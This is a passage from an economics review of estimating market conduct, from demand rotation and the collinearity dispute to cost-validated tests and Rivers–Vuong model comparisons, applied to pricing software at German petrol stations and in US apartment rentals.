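where α is a fixed number and s is any function of output. A single variable can now be enough if it changes the slope and the level of demand together. The variable z in P = 10 + 4z − (1 + z)Q does this, turning 10 − Q into 14 − 2Q as z goes from 0 to 1.

The parallel shift is the case α = 0. With α = 1 and s constant, the slope changes but the intercept stays the same, as happens to a linear demand curve when more customers of the same kind arrive. Doubling their number turns 10 − Q into 10 − Q/2. A cartel with a flat cost of 2 would then sell eight units at a price of 6, and so would price-takers with a flat cost of 6. Neither growth in the number of customers nor a parallel shift can separate the two explanations alone, but an investigator who observed both could do so, because together they change the level and the slope of demand.

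There is an exception when α equals −1/θ. For a cartel, θ is 1, so demand in this case is r(X)/Q + s(Q) and revenue is r(X) + Q·s(Q). The cartel collects r(X) however much it sells, so changes in r(X) move the price but not output. Any other value of θ would predict a change in output. An investigator could hardly rely on this exception, since it requires the demand curve to match the unknown θ.

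The rotation illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose the sellers are price-takers and stay at Q = 4 and P = 6 when demand rotates. The first observation is also consistent with a cartel whose marginal cost is 2. After the rotation, marginal revenue at four units is −2, so the cartel explanation would require the marginal cost of the fourth unit to be −2. The cartel explanation fails because a change in customers' tastes shouldn't alter what a unit costs to supply.

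Matsumura and Otani ask when a false value θ* can escape this trap. They write down the marginal cost that θ* would require and demand that it not vary with X. This gives differential equations whose solutions are the family above. For every member of the family outside the exception, they also construct the cost function that makes θ* fit:

MC* = [(1 + θ*α)·MC + (θ* − θ)·(Q·s′(Q) − α·s(Q))] / (1 + θα),

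where s′(Q) is the slope of s. For a parallel shift and a true cartel with a flat cost of 2, α is 0, s(Q) is −Q and θ is 1. Setting θ* to 0 gives MC* = 2 + Q, the rising cost that let price-takers pass for a cartel.

The theorem also undercuts an argument in the paper's October 2024 version, which offered a separable demand curve of the form Q^α·r(X) as a counterexample to Lau because θ could be recovered from it. That curve belongs to the family that the 2026 version rules out. With such a curve, a different θ only multiplies the implied marginal cost by a constant. The 2024 version could recover θ because its cost function had no free constant to absorb the difference, which in effect assumed that the general level of cost was known.

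Even the word "exactly" in the new theorem seems too strong when marginal cost is flat and only the number of customers, N, changes. Take the demand curve P = e^(−Q/N), which is not in the family. A cartel with a marginal cost of 0.62 charges 0.80 for any N, and so do price-takers with a marginal cost of 0.80. The same happens with other demand curves, because with flat costs a cartel's best price doesn't depend on the number of identical customers. Growth in a website's traffic is easy to observe, but it may not help determine how the sellers compete.

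The theorem also assumes that the investigator knows the demand curve, that there are no unobserved shocks, and that no variable affects both demand and cost. A holiday rush that raises delivery costs along with demand would violate the last condition. Kenneth Corts has objected that the conduct equation can itself give the wrong answer when sellers sustain high prices through repeated interaction.

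### The dispute over collinearity

A regression may fail to estimate θ even if θ is identified in theory. Perloff and Shen (2001) claimed in *Collinearity in Linear Structural Models of Market Power* that this always happens in the linear model. They counted over a hundred studies that had used the general approach, many with linear demand and cost.

Perloff and Shen's objection concerns the regression of price on the cost variables, output Q, and Z·Q, where Z is a variable that changes the slope of demand. Separating θ from the slope of marginal cost requires Q and Z·Q to move independently. Perloff and Shen argued that in a linear market without random noise, the explanatory variables are perfectly collinear, meaning that some weighted sum of them is always constant, so their separate effects can't be estimated. With noise, the effects can be estimated, but the estimates are unstable. They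 simulated 1,000 data sets of 50 observations each, with a true θ of 0.5. The average estimate was −0.31 with almost no noise and −1.53, with a standard deviation of 30, at the highest noise level.

*Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2023) identifies the mistake. The constant sum in the proof includes a demand shifter that is not in the pricing regression. When the shifter varies independently, the variables in the regression no longer have an exact linear relationship. The simulations did not reveal this because Perloff and Shen had set the shifter's effect to zero.

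With the shifter restored and almost no noise, the typical error in θ fell to about 0.001, even with 50 observations. With moderate noise, the typical error was 0.35 with 50 observations and 0.06 with 1,000. More data did not help without the shifter, as the average estimate from 1,000 observations was still −0.18 when there was almost no noise.

The 2026 theorem explains both sets of results. Perloff and Shen simulated the demand curve P = 10 − (1 + Z)Q, in which Z changes the slope but leaves the intercept at 10. This is the case α = 1, in which two different values of θ can fit perfectly. They were right to distrust the estimates from that market, but the missing shifter caused the problem, not the linear form.

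The repaired method still needs a lot of data. At the highest noise level, estimates from 50 observations were useless even with the shifter. Matsumura and Otani (2024) turned to a model in logarithms in *Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets*. Their estimates of θ were off by tens of thousands on average until they imposed limits that ruled out impossible markets.

### Rotations an investigator could find or create

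Bresnahan suggested using the price of a substitute to rotate demand, and an investigator can often look that price up. Whether a change in it rotates demand depends on the shape of the demand curve. Under the logit formula of the standard simulated market, a cheaper substitute lowers the price customers will pay by the same amount at every total quantity when both sellers charge the same price. The demand curve therefore shifts in parallel instead of rotating, which would distinguish a cartel from competing sellers only if the investigator also knew something about the shape of marginal cost.

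A change in the mix of customers is more promising. *Bridging Quasi-Experimental and Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers* (Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto, 2025) shows that with a single demand slope, a linear model can identify how conduct changed after a merger but not what it was before. Estimating separate demand curves for two groups, such as business and leisure passengers, is enough to identify the earlier conduct too. A similar approach may work for online sellers if hurried customers and bargain hunters shop at different hours and cost the same to serve.

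A platform could also rotate demand by paying half of every buyer's bill, which would leave the sellers' costs unchanged. Buyers would then accept listed prices twice as high, so demand would go from 10 − Q to 20 − 2Q. Price-takers with a marginal cost of 2 + Q would charge 8 and sell six units, while a cartel with a constant marginal cost of 2 would charge 11 and sell 4.5. A subsidy of 2 per unit would instead move demand to 12 − Q, the shift that cannot separate the two explanations.

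Many learning agents try random prices, which are unrelated to other factors that affect demand. If the logs show which prices were random, those prices could make it easier for an investigator to estimate the demand curve that the theorem takes as known.

The harder problem is that the agents have to notice the rotation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) considers an authority that can query frozen pricing policies, in a sandbox or under disclosure rules. That authority could simulate any demand curve, but a frozen program that sees only past prices, like the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues once training ends, cannot detect the change. Suppose the programs had learned to charge the cartel price of 6 when demand was 10 − Q. After the rotation to 14 − 2Q, they would still charge 6 and customers would still buy four units. Price-takers would also keep the same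 price and quantity, so the investigator would estimate a θ of 0 for a perfect cartel.

Even programs that continue to learn may adapt too slowly to help an investigator. At one price change every 15 minutes, the fastest of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would need more than 11 years to settle. The more advanced algorithms in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) learned collusive prices much faster in some runs, and software that re-estimates demand every night might respond within days. An investigator would need to know which kind of program set the prices before treating an unchanged price as evidence of competition.

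## How badly do conduct estimates fail, and does comparing models do better?

Like a frozen program, a cartel may keep its price steady when demand changes. If its members agree on one price and stick to it, an estimate of θ can make them look like perfect competitors. Corts (1998), in *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power*, showed that the method itself causes this error. The estimate depends on how much the markup changes with demand, but an authority wants to know how large the markup is.

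### How a cartel can look like perfect competition

Suppose a cartel's marginal cost is 2 for every unit, and it always charges 6. When demand moves from 10 − Q to 12 − Q, its sales rise from four units to six. An investigator doesn't know the cost but assumes, correctly, that it is flat, so a parallel shift in demand should be enough to estimate θ. For these demand curves the conduct equation is

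P = MC + θQ.

On a graph of price against sales, θ is the slope of a straight line, and marginal cost is the price at which the line meets the vertical axis. The price was 6 in both periods, so the estimated slope is 0 and the estimated cost is 6. The investigator concludes that the sellers are price-takers and that customers have not overpaid, but customers overpaid by 4 on every unit. Calculated from the true cost, θ was 1 in the first period and 0.67 in the second. Further shifts in demand would only add points to the same flat line.

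The equation assumes that a parallel shift in demand changes the markup in proportion to sales. Price-takers, quantity-setters and perfect cartels all behave that way, but a cartel that must deter cheating may not. *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models* (Kim and Knittel, 2004) illustrates this with Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's model, in which a temporary boom makes cheating more tempting.

Suppose two sellers of identical goods have a marginal cost of 2. Each values next period's profit half as much as today's, and if either undercuts the other, neither will earn anything in later periods. When demand is 10 − Q, they charge the cartel price of 6 and earn 8 each. A seller that undercut the other would take the whole profit of 16, gaining 8 today but losing future profits also worth 8, so neither has an incentive to cheat. When demand is 12 − Q, the cartel price would be 7 and the joint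 profit 25. Cheating would then gain a seller 12.5, which is more than it would lose. To remove the incentive to cheat, the sellers have to cut their price to 4, where they sell eight units and the joint profit is again 16.

The investigator sees the price fall from 6 to 4 as sales rise from four units to eight. From this, the investigator estimates θ at −0.5 and cost at 8, which would mean the sellers competed so hard that they lost money on every unit, when their actual markups were 4 and 2.

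A very patient cartel, by contrast, would raise its price from 6 to 7, and the investigator would correctly estimate a θ of 1 and a cost of 2. The method therefore works for perfect cartels and for sellers who are not colluding, but it can fail for imperfect cartels, usually by making them look more competitive than they are.

### A repair that needs data on each seller

Puller (2009), in *Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding*, proposed a way to correct the error. The need to prevent cheating adds an extra term to the cartel's pricing equation. Nobody can observe the term, but it is the same for every seller in a given period. An investigator with data on individual sellers can therefore give each period its own constant, which absorbs the term, and estimate conduct from the differences between sellers within a period:

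markup of seller i = θᵢ × (steepness of demand) × (sales of seller i) + constant for the period.

Here θᵢ is 0 for price-takers, 1 for quantity-setters and N for a cartel of N sellers. Dividing θᵢ by N gives the 0-to-1 scale used so far.

The repair requires data on each seller's output and either measurements or a model of each seller's costs. Puller derives the equation for identical sellers with equal shares, but the regression relies on differences between sellers within a period, and identical sellers would have none. He says a single constant per period would still be enough if the sellers differed, but he does not work out how a cartel of unequal sellers would divide its sales.

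The repair also works only for what Puller calls efficient tacit collusion, in which the sellers earn as much as they can without giving anyone a reason to cheat. The fixed-price cartel does not meet this condition. At a price of 6 and a cost of 2, every member has a markup of 4 however much it sells, so the regression would give a slope of 0, the value for price-taking, and the period constants would absorb the whole markup. Learning agents may not meet the condition either. Luo and colleagues found high prices without credible threats among their trained programs, so there is little reason to expect such programs to settle on the most profitable prices that threats could sustain.

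### Estimates checked against known costs

A few industries have left cost records good enough for economists to check these estimates. Genesove and Mullin (1998), in *Testing static oligopoly models*, studied sugar refining on the US East Coast from 1890 to 1914. Refiners needed 107.5 pounds of raw sugar to make 100 pounds of refined sugar, and testimony and government audits suggest their other costs were about 26 cents per 100 pounds refined. At the average raw price of $3.30 per 100 pounds, marginal cost was about $3.81, compared with an average refined price of $4.03. Multiplying the percentage markup by the elasticity of demand gives a θ of about 0.10.

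Genesove and Mullin then estimated θ as if they had no cost data. Demand rotated every summer, when fruit canning made buyers less sensitive to the price of sugar. Under their linear demand curve, a monopolist would have charged about $1.05 more in the canning season. The actual price, adjusted for the price of raw sugar, rose by 8 cents. Their estimate of θ was 0.038, with a standard error of 0.024, which was low enough to rule out monopoly but too imprecise to rule out perfect competition. The estimates also put marginal cost at about $3.94, which was only about 3 percent too high but reduced the apparent markup from 22 cents to 9.

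The estimate was too low because competition was strongest in the canning season, a mild case of the problem Corts described. The method was better at measuring changes. During two price wars, θ fell by 0.127 according to the cost data and by 0.112 according to the estimates. Genesove and Mullin concluded that their results largely validated the method, but said sugar was extraordinarily well suited to it.

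In Britain's wholesale electricity market, two suppliers faced customers who barely responded to price, so most models predicted prices far above marginal cost. Wolfram (1999), in *Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market*, found that prices were above marginal cost but far lower than the models predicted. She suggested that regulation, the threat of new entrants or the suppliers' financial contracts might have kept prices down. Matsumura and Otani (2023), in *Challenges in Statistically Rejecting the Perfect Competition Hypothesis Using Imperfect Competition Data*, list her directly measured conduct parameter θ as about 0.05 and her estimate as 0.01, from 25,639 observations. The estimate was consistent with both perfect competition and the measured value.

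The results were worse in California. Kim and Knittel used hourly electricity prices from 1998 to 2000 and engineering data on each power plant's running costs. With the cost data, the measured θ was between 0.070 and 0.073 for all three common demand-curve formulas they used. Without the cost data, the estimate was 0.063 with a linear demand curve but 0.162 and 0.226 with the other two. An investigator without cost data could not have known which estimate to trust.

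The Californian estimates also failed to track changes in θ. When measured from cost data, θ was highest at peak hours on weekdays, but the estimates were highest at weekends. The estimates also showed a marked rise in market power in 2000, when the measured θ hardly changed. The markup did rise that year, but mainly because demand had become less sensitive to price.

| Market | Observations | θ measured from costs | θ estimated without costs | Error |
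|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sugar, 1890–1914 | 97 quarters | 0.10 | 0.04 | Too low |
| US whiskey, 1882–1898 | 38 | 0.09 | 0.12 to 0.35 | Too high |
| British electricity | 25,639 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Too low |
| Californian electricity, 1998–2000 | Hourly | 0.07 | 0.06, 0.16 or 0.23 | Slightly low or far too high |

Matsumura and Otani report the whiskey figures from a study by Karen Clay and Werner Troesken. Because the errors run in both directions, an authority couldn't correct for them with a standard adjustment. The measured values also need some caution. In 45 percent of hours, the Californian electricity price was below the measured marginal cost, probably because restarting a power plant is expensive. Kim and Knittel treated cost as equal to price in those hours. A later study of the same market, Puller (2007), put θ at about 0.2. Matsumura and Otani found an error in one step of the original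 sugar regression, so the exact estimate is less reliable than it looks.

Prices in all four markets were fairly close to competitive, with a measured θ of 0.10 or less. These studies therefore provide little evidence about strong cartels, where Corts expected the method to perform worst.

### How much data it takes to reject perfect competition

Noise is a separate problem from the bias that Corts described. Matsumura and Otani approximate the chance of correctly rejecting perfect competition as

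1 − Φ(1.96 − θ√T/σ),

where T is the number of markets observed, σ measures the noise in the estimate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance depends on θ multiplied by the square root of T. Detecting a θ of 0.1 therefore takes 100 times as many markets as detecting a θ of 1.

Their simulations used linear demand and cost curves, with 100 artificial data sets for each setting. With five equal quantity-setting sellers, for whom θ is 0.2, a sample of 1,000 markets was too small to reject perfect competition 80 percent of the time, however strongly demand rotated. With 20 sellers, tests on even a very large sample rejected it only about 70 percent of the time. Results were almost the same with the statistically most efficient instruments, which are the variables that supply the outside variation for the estimate.

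Matsumura and Otani conclude that studies of a few dozen markets failed to reject perfect competition mainly because the samples were small. That is plausible for sugar, where the standard error was more than half the size of the estimate. But a larger sample would not have exposed the fixed-price cartel, because the estimate would have been more precise but still wrong.

Pricing software produces a lot of data, but perhaps less information than the volume suggests. A product whose price changes every ten minutes yields about 1,000 observations in a week. If demand rotates only when the season changes, nearly all of those observations are redundant for estimating conduct.

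Perfect competition is also the wrong standard for most cases. RBB Economics' *Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011), a consultancy report for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, notes that competition authorities rarely use perfect competition as a benchmark, because nearly all firms price above marginal cost. In the standard simulated market, the one-shot Nash price corresponds to a θ of about 0.11. If the noise is the same, distinguishing a θ of 0.2 from 0.11 takes about five times as many observations as distinguishing it from 0.

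### Testing a short list of models

Even a precise estimate can be hard to interpret. With five sellers, a θ of 0.4 lies between the values for quantity-setting and for a cartel, and RBB Economics notes that such a number matches no economic model. Many economists therefore prefer to write down a few specific models of how the sellers behave and see which one fits best. The procedure has four steps:

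1. Estimate the demand curve.
2. For each model, calculate the markup that the sellers would have chosen, given the observed prices and sales.
3. Subtract that markup from the price to get the marginal cost the model implies.
4. Check whether the implied cost changes with something that should not affect cost.

The last step depends on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable shifts markups but is unrelated to unobserved costs. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) builds on work by Steven Berry and Philip Haile, who showed that many variables can play this role, including rivals' costs, the number and features of competing products, and the local population's age and income. The rotation of demand in the previous section is another example.

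Suppose the two sellers in the standard simulated market are a perfect cartel with a marginal cost of 1. They charge 1.925 in ordinary towns and 2.31 in "keen" towns, where customers will pay 0.50 more for either version. An analyst who doesn't know the cost compares the one-shot Nash model with joint maximisation. The last two rows of the table show the results if the analyst gets demand slightly wrong, using 0.30 for differentiation instead of the true 0.25.

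| | Ordinary towns | Keen towns |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| Implied cost, one-shot Nash | 1.53 | 1.89 |
| Implied cost, joint maximisation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Implied cost, one-shot Nash, wrong demand | 1.45 | 1.81 |
| Implied cost, joint maximisation, wrong demand | 0.82 | 0.74 |

With the correct demand curve, the one-shot Nash model fits only if supplying keen customers costs 0.36 more. If customers' tastes are unrelated to costs, as the analyst assumes, that model must be wrong. But the cost difference might be real if wages and delivery costs are also higher in the keen towns and the analyst hasn't measured them.

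With the wrong demand curve, neither implied cost is constant. A test that judges each model separately would reject both, including the true one, once the sample was large enough. The Rivers–Vuong test, named after Douglas Rivers and Quang Vuong, instead asks which model fits less badly. When there is only one such variable z, a model's lack of fit is

L = (covariance of z with implied cost)² / (variance of z),

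after removing the effect of any costs the analyst can observe. The test statistic is

√n × (L₁ − L₂) / s,

where n is the number of observations and s measures the noise in the difference. If the statistic is above 1.96, the test rejects equal fit in favour of model 2, and if it is below −1.96, in favour of model 1. In the example, the lack of fit is about 20 times as large for the one-shot Nash model as for joint maximisation, so a large enough sample would lead to the right choice despite the error in demand.

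Duarte and colleagues liken comparing models to the legal standard of a "preponderance of the evidence", and testing each model separately to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Every estimated demand curve is somewhat wrong, so the lower standard is often the only usable one. The comparison still fails if the error in demand is large enough to bring the wrong model closer to the truth than the right one.

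### When the comparison has no power

The comparison also needs an instrument, a variable that affects the models' markups differently. An instrument is weak if its effects on those markups barely differ. For example, a retailer that charges the same price nationwide will hardly respond to a rival's costs in one town, so differences in local costs would be nearly useless for testing how that retailer competes, however many towns the data cover.

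In some cases no valid instrument exists. Duarte and colleagues consider a seller whose markup always equals its cost, and an analyst choosing between two wrong models, one with a markup of half the cost and the other with a markup of twice the cost. The markups depend only on cost, and a valid instrument is by definition unrelated to the unobserved part of cost, so the analyst cannot use the data to choose between the models. This is a concern for simple pricing software that adds a fixed percentage to cost.

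When the instruments are weak, the usual threshold of 1.96 is unreliable, and the test may have almost no chance of detecting a real difference. Duarte and colleagues therefore provide an F-statistic that measures instrument strength, to be reported alongside the result. In one of their illustrative cases with a single instrument, F must exceed 20.5 for the analyst to be confident that the test has at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a difference under the best conditions. For a 50 percent chance, the threshold is 12.4. With two to nine instruments, false positives are a minor problem, since a test designed to produce them 5 percent of the time does so at most 7.5 percent of the time. The main danger is missing a real difference, so a finding of "no difference" is weak evidence when F is low.

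They tried the method on 205,123 observations of US yogurt sales from 1,309 stores in 2010, to find out whether manufacturers or supermarkets set the retail price, and on what terms. They dropped one of their five models, collusion among manufacturers, because it implied negative marginal costs for 32 percent of observations. When they tested the other four separately, they rejected all of them.

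The results of the Rivers–Vuong comparisons depended on the instruments. Two sets of instruments were strong: the number of competing products, and the age and income of local people. Either set left only the model in which manufacturers set retail prices. Rivals' transport costs eliminated only one of the four models, and measures of product similarity eliminated none. Duarte and colleagues attribute these two results to weak instruments and conclude that manufacturers set the prices. In the earlier yogurt study they were revisiting, Sofia Villas-Boas had favoured a model in which retailers set them.

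Instrument weakness doesn't fully explain the result for transport costs. In the direct comparison between Villas-Boas's preferred model and theirs, that instrument was strong, with an F of 106.8. The test statistic was −1.99, just enough to favour her model. The preference disappeared once they corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is not much evidence against their conclusion. It does show that two reasonable instruments can favour different models in the same market.

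### The analyst still chooses the benchmark

A Rivers–Vuong test can select only from the models on the analyst's list. If all of them are wrong, the model it selects may depend on the instruments used. Duarte and colleagues give the example of two sellers who compete by choosing quantities, while the analyst considers only perfect competition and one-shot Nash pricing. Using differences in rivals' costs as instruments favours perfect competition, but using differences in the sellers' own products can favour Nash pricing. Duarte and colleagues recommend testing each set of instruments separately and keeping both models if different sets give strong evidence for different models. This would reveal some errors in the list, but not an error that led every set of instruments to favour the same wrong model.

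The fixed-price cartel shows how serious such an error can be. Its price stays at 6 while sales rise from four units to six. Price-taking implies a cost of 6 in both periods. Joint maximisation implies that cost fell from 2 to 0, because a perfect cartel would have raised its price if its cost had stayed at 2. The test therefore selects price-taking, although the sellers are a cartel with a markup of 4. Comparing models does not by itself solve the problem that Corts identified.

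Suppose the analyst suspects this and adds a third model, a cartel with a constant markup of 4. It implies a cost of 2 in both periods and fits as well as price-taking. The test cannot tell the two models apart, even though customers overpaid by 4 per unit if the cartel model is right. Only some knowledge of the cost would show which is right. A rough figure from the sellers' accounts might be enough here, since the cartel model implies a cost of 2 and price-taking implies 6.

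The choice of model also determines the size of the alleged harm. In the ordinary towns of the earlier example, customers overpaid by 0.45 if the analyst chooses joint maximisation, and by nothing under the one-shot Nash model. If the sellers were only partly coordinating, both estimates would be wrong, and the analyst would have to add models with intermediate values of τ, the weight each seller puts on its rival's profit. The same limitation applies to economists' comparison of models for apartment rents set by software.

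Learning agents make the list of candidate models harder to write. The sellers in Baek and colleagues' study, who ignored their rivals' prices when estimating demand, often ended up charging nearly what a cartel would. A test that compared only one-shot Nash pricing and joint maximisation would probably favour joint maximisation, and an authority might take that as evidence of coordination. To test the innocent explanation, the analyst would have to add a model of the sellers' particular program and calculate the markups it would produce, which requires knowing how the program learns and what data it uses.

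## What benchmarks have studies of deployed pricing software used?

Economists who studied pricing software at German petrol stations and in American apartment buildings had no access to the programs, so they could not calculate what each program would have charged on its own. In Germany, they compared stations that used the software with stations that didn't. In the main apartment study, the researchers made a similar comparison, but the rents charged by landlords without the software turned out to be a poor estimate of competitive rents. They instead used a model in which each landlord maximises their own profit.

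### Petrol stations with and without the software

Pricing software that learns from its own results became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. Germany makes stations' prices public, but no public record shows which stations use pricing software, so the team had to infer this from how prices behaved.

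Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, describe the method in an article with the same title. For each station, the team looked for the week in which each of four pricing behaviors changed most sharply: how often the station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. The team counted a station as using the software if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met that standard, and most of the changes came in summer 2017.

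Stations that buy software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, so the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise new technology, which gives a station a reason to adopt unrelated to its local market. Using this prediction, the team estimated that the software raised margins by about 15 percent.

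Margins rose only at stations that had a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station used the software, and they were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where no station did. The size of the increase is less settled than this pattern. The 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors reported increases of 9 percent overall and 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. MSI (2024), a marketing institute, reported 30 percent for markets with full adoption when it announced a talk by Ershov.

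The comparison between stations assumes that head offices affected margins only by encouraging adoption. A brand that introduced the software and also told its stations to stop matching discounts would violate that assumption. The comparison with monopoly stations assumes that software without coordination would help a monopolist about as much as a station with competitors. That is doubtful, because a monopolist has no competitors' prices to respond to. But the software didn't help stations whose competitor had no software, as it should have if it were simply better at responding to prices.

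A learning error could produce the same pattern. Baek and colleagues' two programs ignored competitors' prices, yet their own prices drifted upward to high levels because both programs were learning at the same time. If German stations used programs like these, margins would rise only where all the stations had adopted them.

The team also found that once every station in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to the punishments that sustain collusion. Reaction speed is one of the four habits that define a user, which explains some of the faster reaction but not the difference between cuts and rises. A program with a simple rule to match every cut would behave the same way. The study makes it likely that the software weakened competition, but it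 doesn't show whether the programs coordinated.

### Two ways software can change rents

American landlords have used pricing software for longer, and the data on apartments include quantities as well as prices. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected yearly rents and occupancy rates for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019, companies using the software managed 25 percent of the buildings and 34 percent of the apartments.

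Until late 2017, nearly all apartment buildings with pricing software used one of two products, RealPage's YieldStar or a rival called LRO. RealPage then bought LRO but seems to have kept the two systems separate. The software recommends a rent for each apartment, and managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the recommendations. RealPage, which settled a US government lawsuit over the software in 2025, says that it uses pooled data to estimate how strongly tenants respond to rents. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that this could mean the response when one building raises its rents, which would lead to competitive rents, or when all of RealPage's customers raise theirs at once, which would lead to something like a cartel's rents.

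They consider two possible effects of the software. It might help landlords react faster when demand changes, which they call responsive pricing. It might also lead its users to charge the rents that maximise their combined profit, which they call coordination. They use "coordination" only to describe the level of rents, not how the rents came about.

In a recession, a landlord with responsive software cuts the rent and fills the building, while a landlord who is slow to react keeps the rent too high and ends up with empty apartments. In a boom, the responsive landlord raises the rent and accepts a few vacancies, while the slow one charges too little. Coordination raises rents and vacancies at any time, so its effects look like those of responsive software in a boom but not in a recession.

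| | Responsive pricing, recession | Responsive pricing, boom | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents, compared with non-users' | Lower | Higher | Higher or equal |
| Users' occupancy, compared with non-users' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Users' rents, as more local buildings adopt | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Users' occupancy, as more local buildings adopt | Falls | Rises | Falls |

Calder-Wang and Kim compared users of pricing software with non-users in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of its rent range. In 2009, during the recession, users' rents were about 4 percent lower, as expected if they were pricing responsively. By 2015, their rents were about 3 percent higher and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. The evidence on occupancy in 2009 is weaker. Users' occupancy was 0.4 percentage points higher, but the margin of error was larger than that, and when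 the analysis used an instrument for adoption, users' occupancy was slightly lower than non-users'.

To look for coordination, they compared users in neighbourhoods where the same software was common with users in neighbourhoods where it was rare. Complete local use of YieldStar, compared with none, was associated with rents 4 percent higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower. For LRO, rents were 7 percent higher and occupancy was 5.6 points lower. The number of neighbours using the other product made no significant difference at this level.

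Responsive pricing alone can't explain why rents rose while occupancy fell. Strong demand can't either, because it would have filled the buildings. Rising costs could explain it if insurance or wages went up most in the neighbourhoods where adoption was spreading, since landlords there would have raised rents and lost tenants without coordinating. Calder-Wang and Kim think this is unlikely but acknowledge that they can't rule it out, so they used a test based on the model comparison described in the previous section.

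### Testing for joint profit maximisation

The test starts with an estimate of demand in ten metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2019. In the model, each renter either chooses one of the types of apartment in the data, such as the two-bedroom apartments in a particular building, or rents somewhere else. Renters with higher incomes care less about the rent. Calder-Wang and Kim fitted the model to the buildings' rents and occupancy and to census surveys that show, for example, how strongly larger households prefer more bedrooms.

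Rents both affect demand and depend on it, so the researchers also needed a variable that moves rents without directly changing how much people want an apartment. They used the number of close substitutes nearby, judged by bedrooms, age and building class, because a landlord with many close competitors has to accept a lower markup.

They estimated that a 1 percent rent rise for one type of apartment loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raised rents by 1 percent, they would lose only 1.3 percent. Landlords could therefore gain by raising rents together.

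The markup under each model depends on τ, here the weight that a landlord puts on the profits of other users of the same software. For a landlord with one type of apartment, the condition for the best rent is

markup = rent/ε + τ × Σ dⱼmⱼ,

where ε is the 3.3 just described. The sum covers the other users of the software. For each of them, dⱼ is the share of the landlord's lost tenants who move to building j, and mⱼ is that building's markup. The formula gives the one-shot Nash markup when τ is 0 and the joint-maximisation markup when τ is 1.

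To calculate the implied costs, Calder-Wang and Kim gave each building its own cost level and let costs rise steeply as the building fills up. They then tested which value of τ leaves implied costs less closely related to the number of close substitutes, which should affect markups but not costs. They could run this test on users without assuming anything about how well non-users set rents, because neither group takes account of the other's profits.

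A Rivers–Vuong statistic above 1.96 favours joint maximisation.

| Landlords tested for joint maximisation | Years | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| LRO users with each other | 2009–2017 | 2.67 |
| RealPage users with each other | 2009–2017 | 2.93 |
| All users of the merged company | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| RealPage users with LRO users | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

The first two figures come from the paper's text. Its results table gives 2.21 and 2.82, which are also significant. The researchers estimated the noise by resampling the data only 50 times, which leaves an error of roughly 10 percent in each statistic. The lower LRO figure is therefore not reliably above 1.96. Both results remained significant when the researchers treated all buildings under one management company as having a single owner.

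The result after the merger fits the evidence that RealPage ran the two systems separately. The test across rival products found nothing significant at any value of τ, but the statistic of 1.92 at τ = 0.1 is too close to the threshold to show that the two groups priced independently.

The test depends on the assumption that the number of close substitutes is unrelated to unobserved changes in cost. If new luxury buildings went up in areas where property insurance was rising quickly, apartments there would gain close substitutes and higher costs at the same time, and the test could favour the wrong model.

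Even if the test is right about the level of rents, it can't identify the cause. Calder-Wang and Kim list several possible causes. The developer might have written joint maximisation into the code, or the programs might have learned it. The software might also have underestimated how strongly tenants respond to rents, because it ignored competitors or analysed its data badly. Calder-Wang and Kim say a positive result is grounds for further investigation but cannot settle whether anyone broke the law.

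### How much did coordination cost?

In 2019, the markup under joint maximisation was on average $25 a month higher than under one-shot Nash pricing, or 1.4 percent of the average rent of $1,798. Multiplied by the roughly 4.2 million American apartments that the software priced, the difference comes to about $105 million a month.

The effect is small mainly because tenants can rent elsewhere. The model implies that 79 percent of renters who leave a building in the data choose a home outside the data. Software users had about a third of the apartments in these cities, split fairly evenly between the two products. If the remaining 21 percent of departing renters spread evenly across the apartments in the data, about 3.4 percent of all departing renters would move to another user of the same software. At a rent of $1,798 and an ε of 3.3, the one-shot Nash markup is about $550, and 3.4 percent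 of that is a little under $20. This rough estimate is close to the full model's $25.

If the merged company had coordinated all its customers, the difference would have been $53. In slides from February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim present $53 as their main estimate, although the paper describes it as hypothetical. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated an average of $70 a month for renters in buildings that used the software.

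Calder-Wang and Kim consider $25 a lower bound, because landlords without the software would probably have charged less too if their competitors had. But $25 could also be too high, because they calculated both markups at the rents landlords actually charged. Lower rents would have filled more apartments, and costs in their model rise steeply when a building is nearly full, so rents would have fallen by less than the difference in markups.

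### Human landlords as a benchmark

Comparing software users with landlords who set rents themselves would be simpler. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how far those landlords' markups were from the one-shot Nash benchmark. A value of 1 means that their markups equalled the benchmark, in which each landlord maximises profit independently, and 1.2 means that they were 20 percent higher.

| Years | Non-users' markup relative to one-shot Nash |
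|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | 1.49 |
| 2012–2015 | 0.79 |
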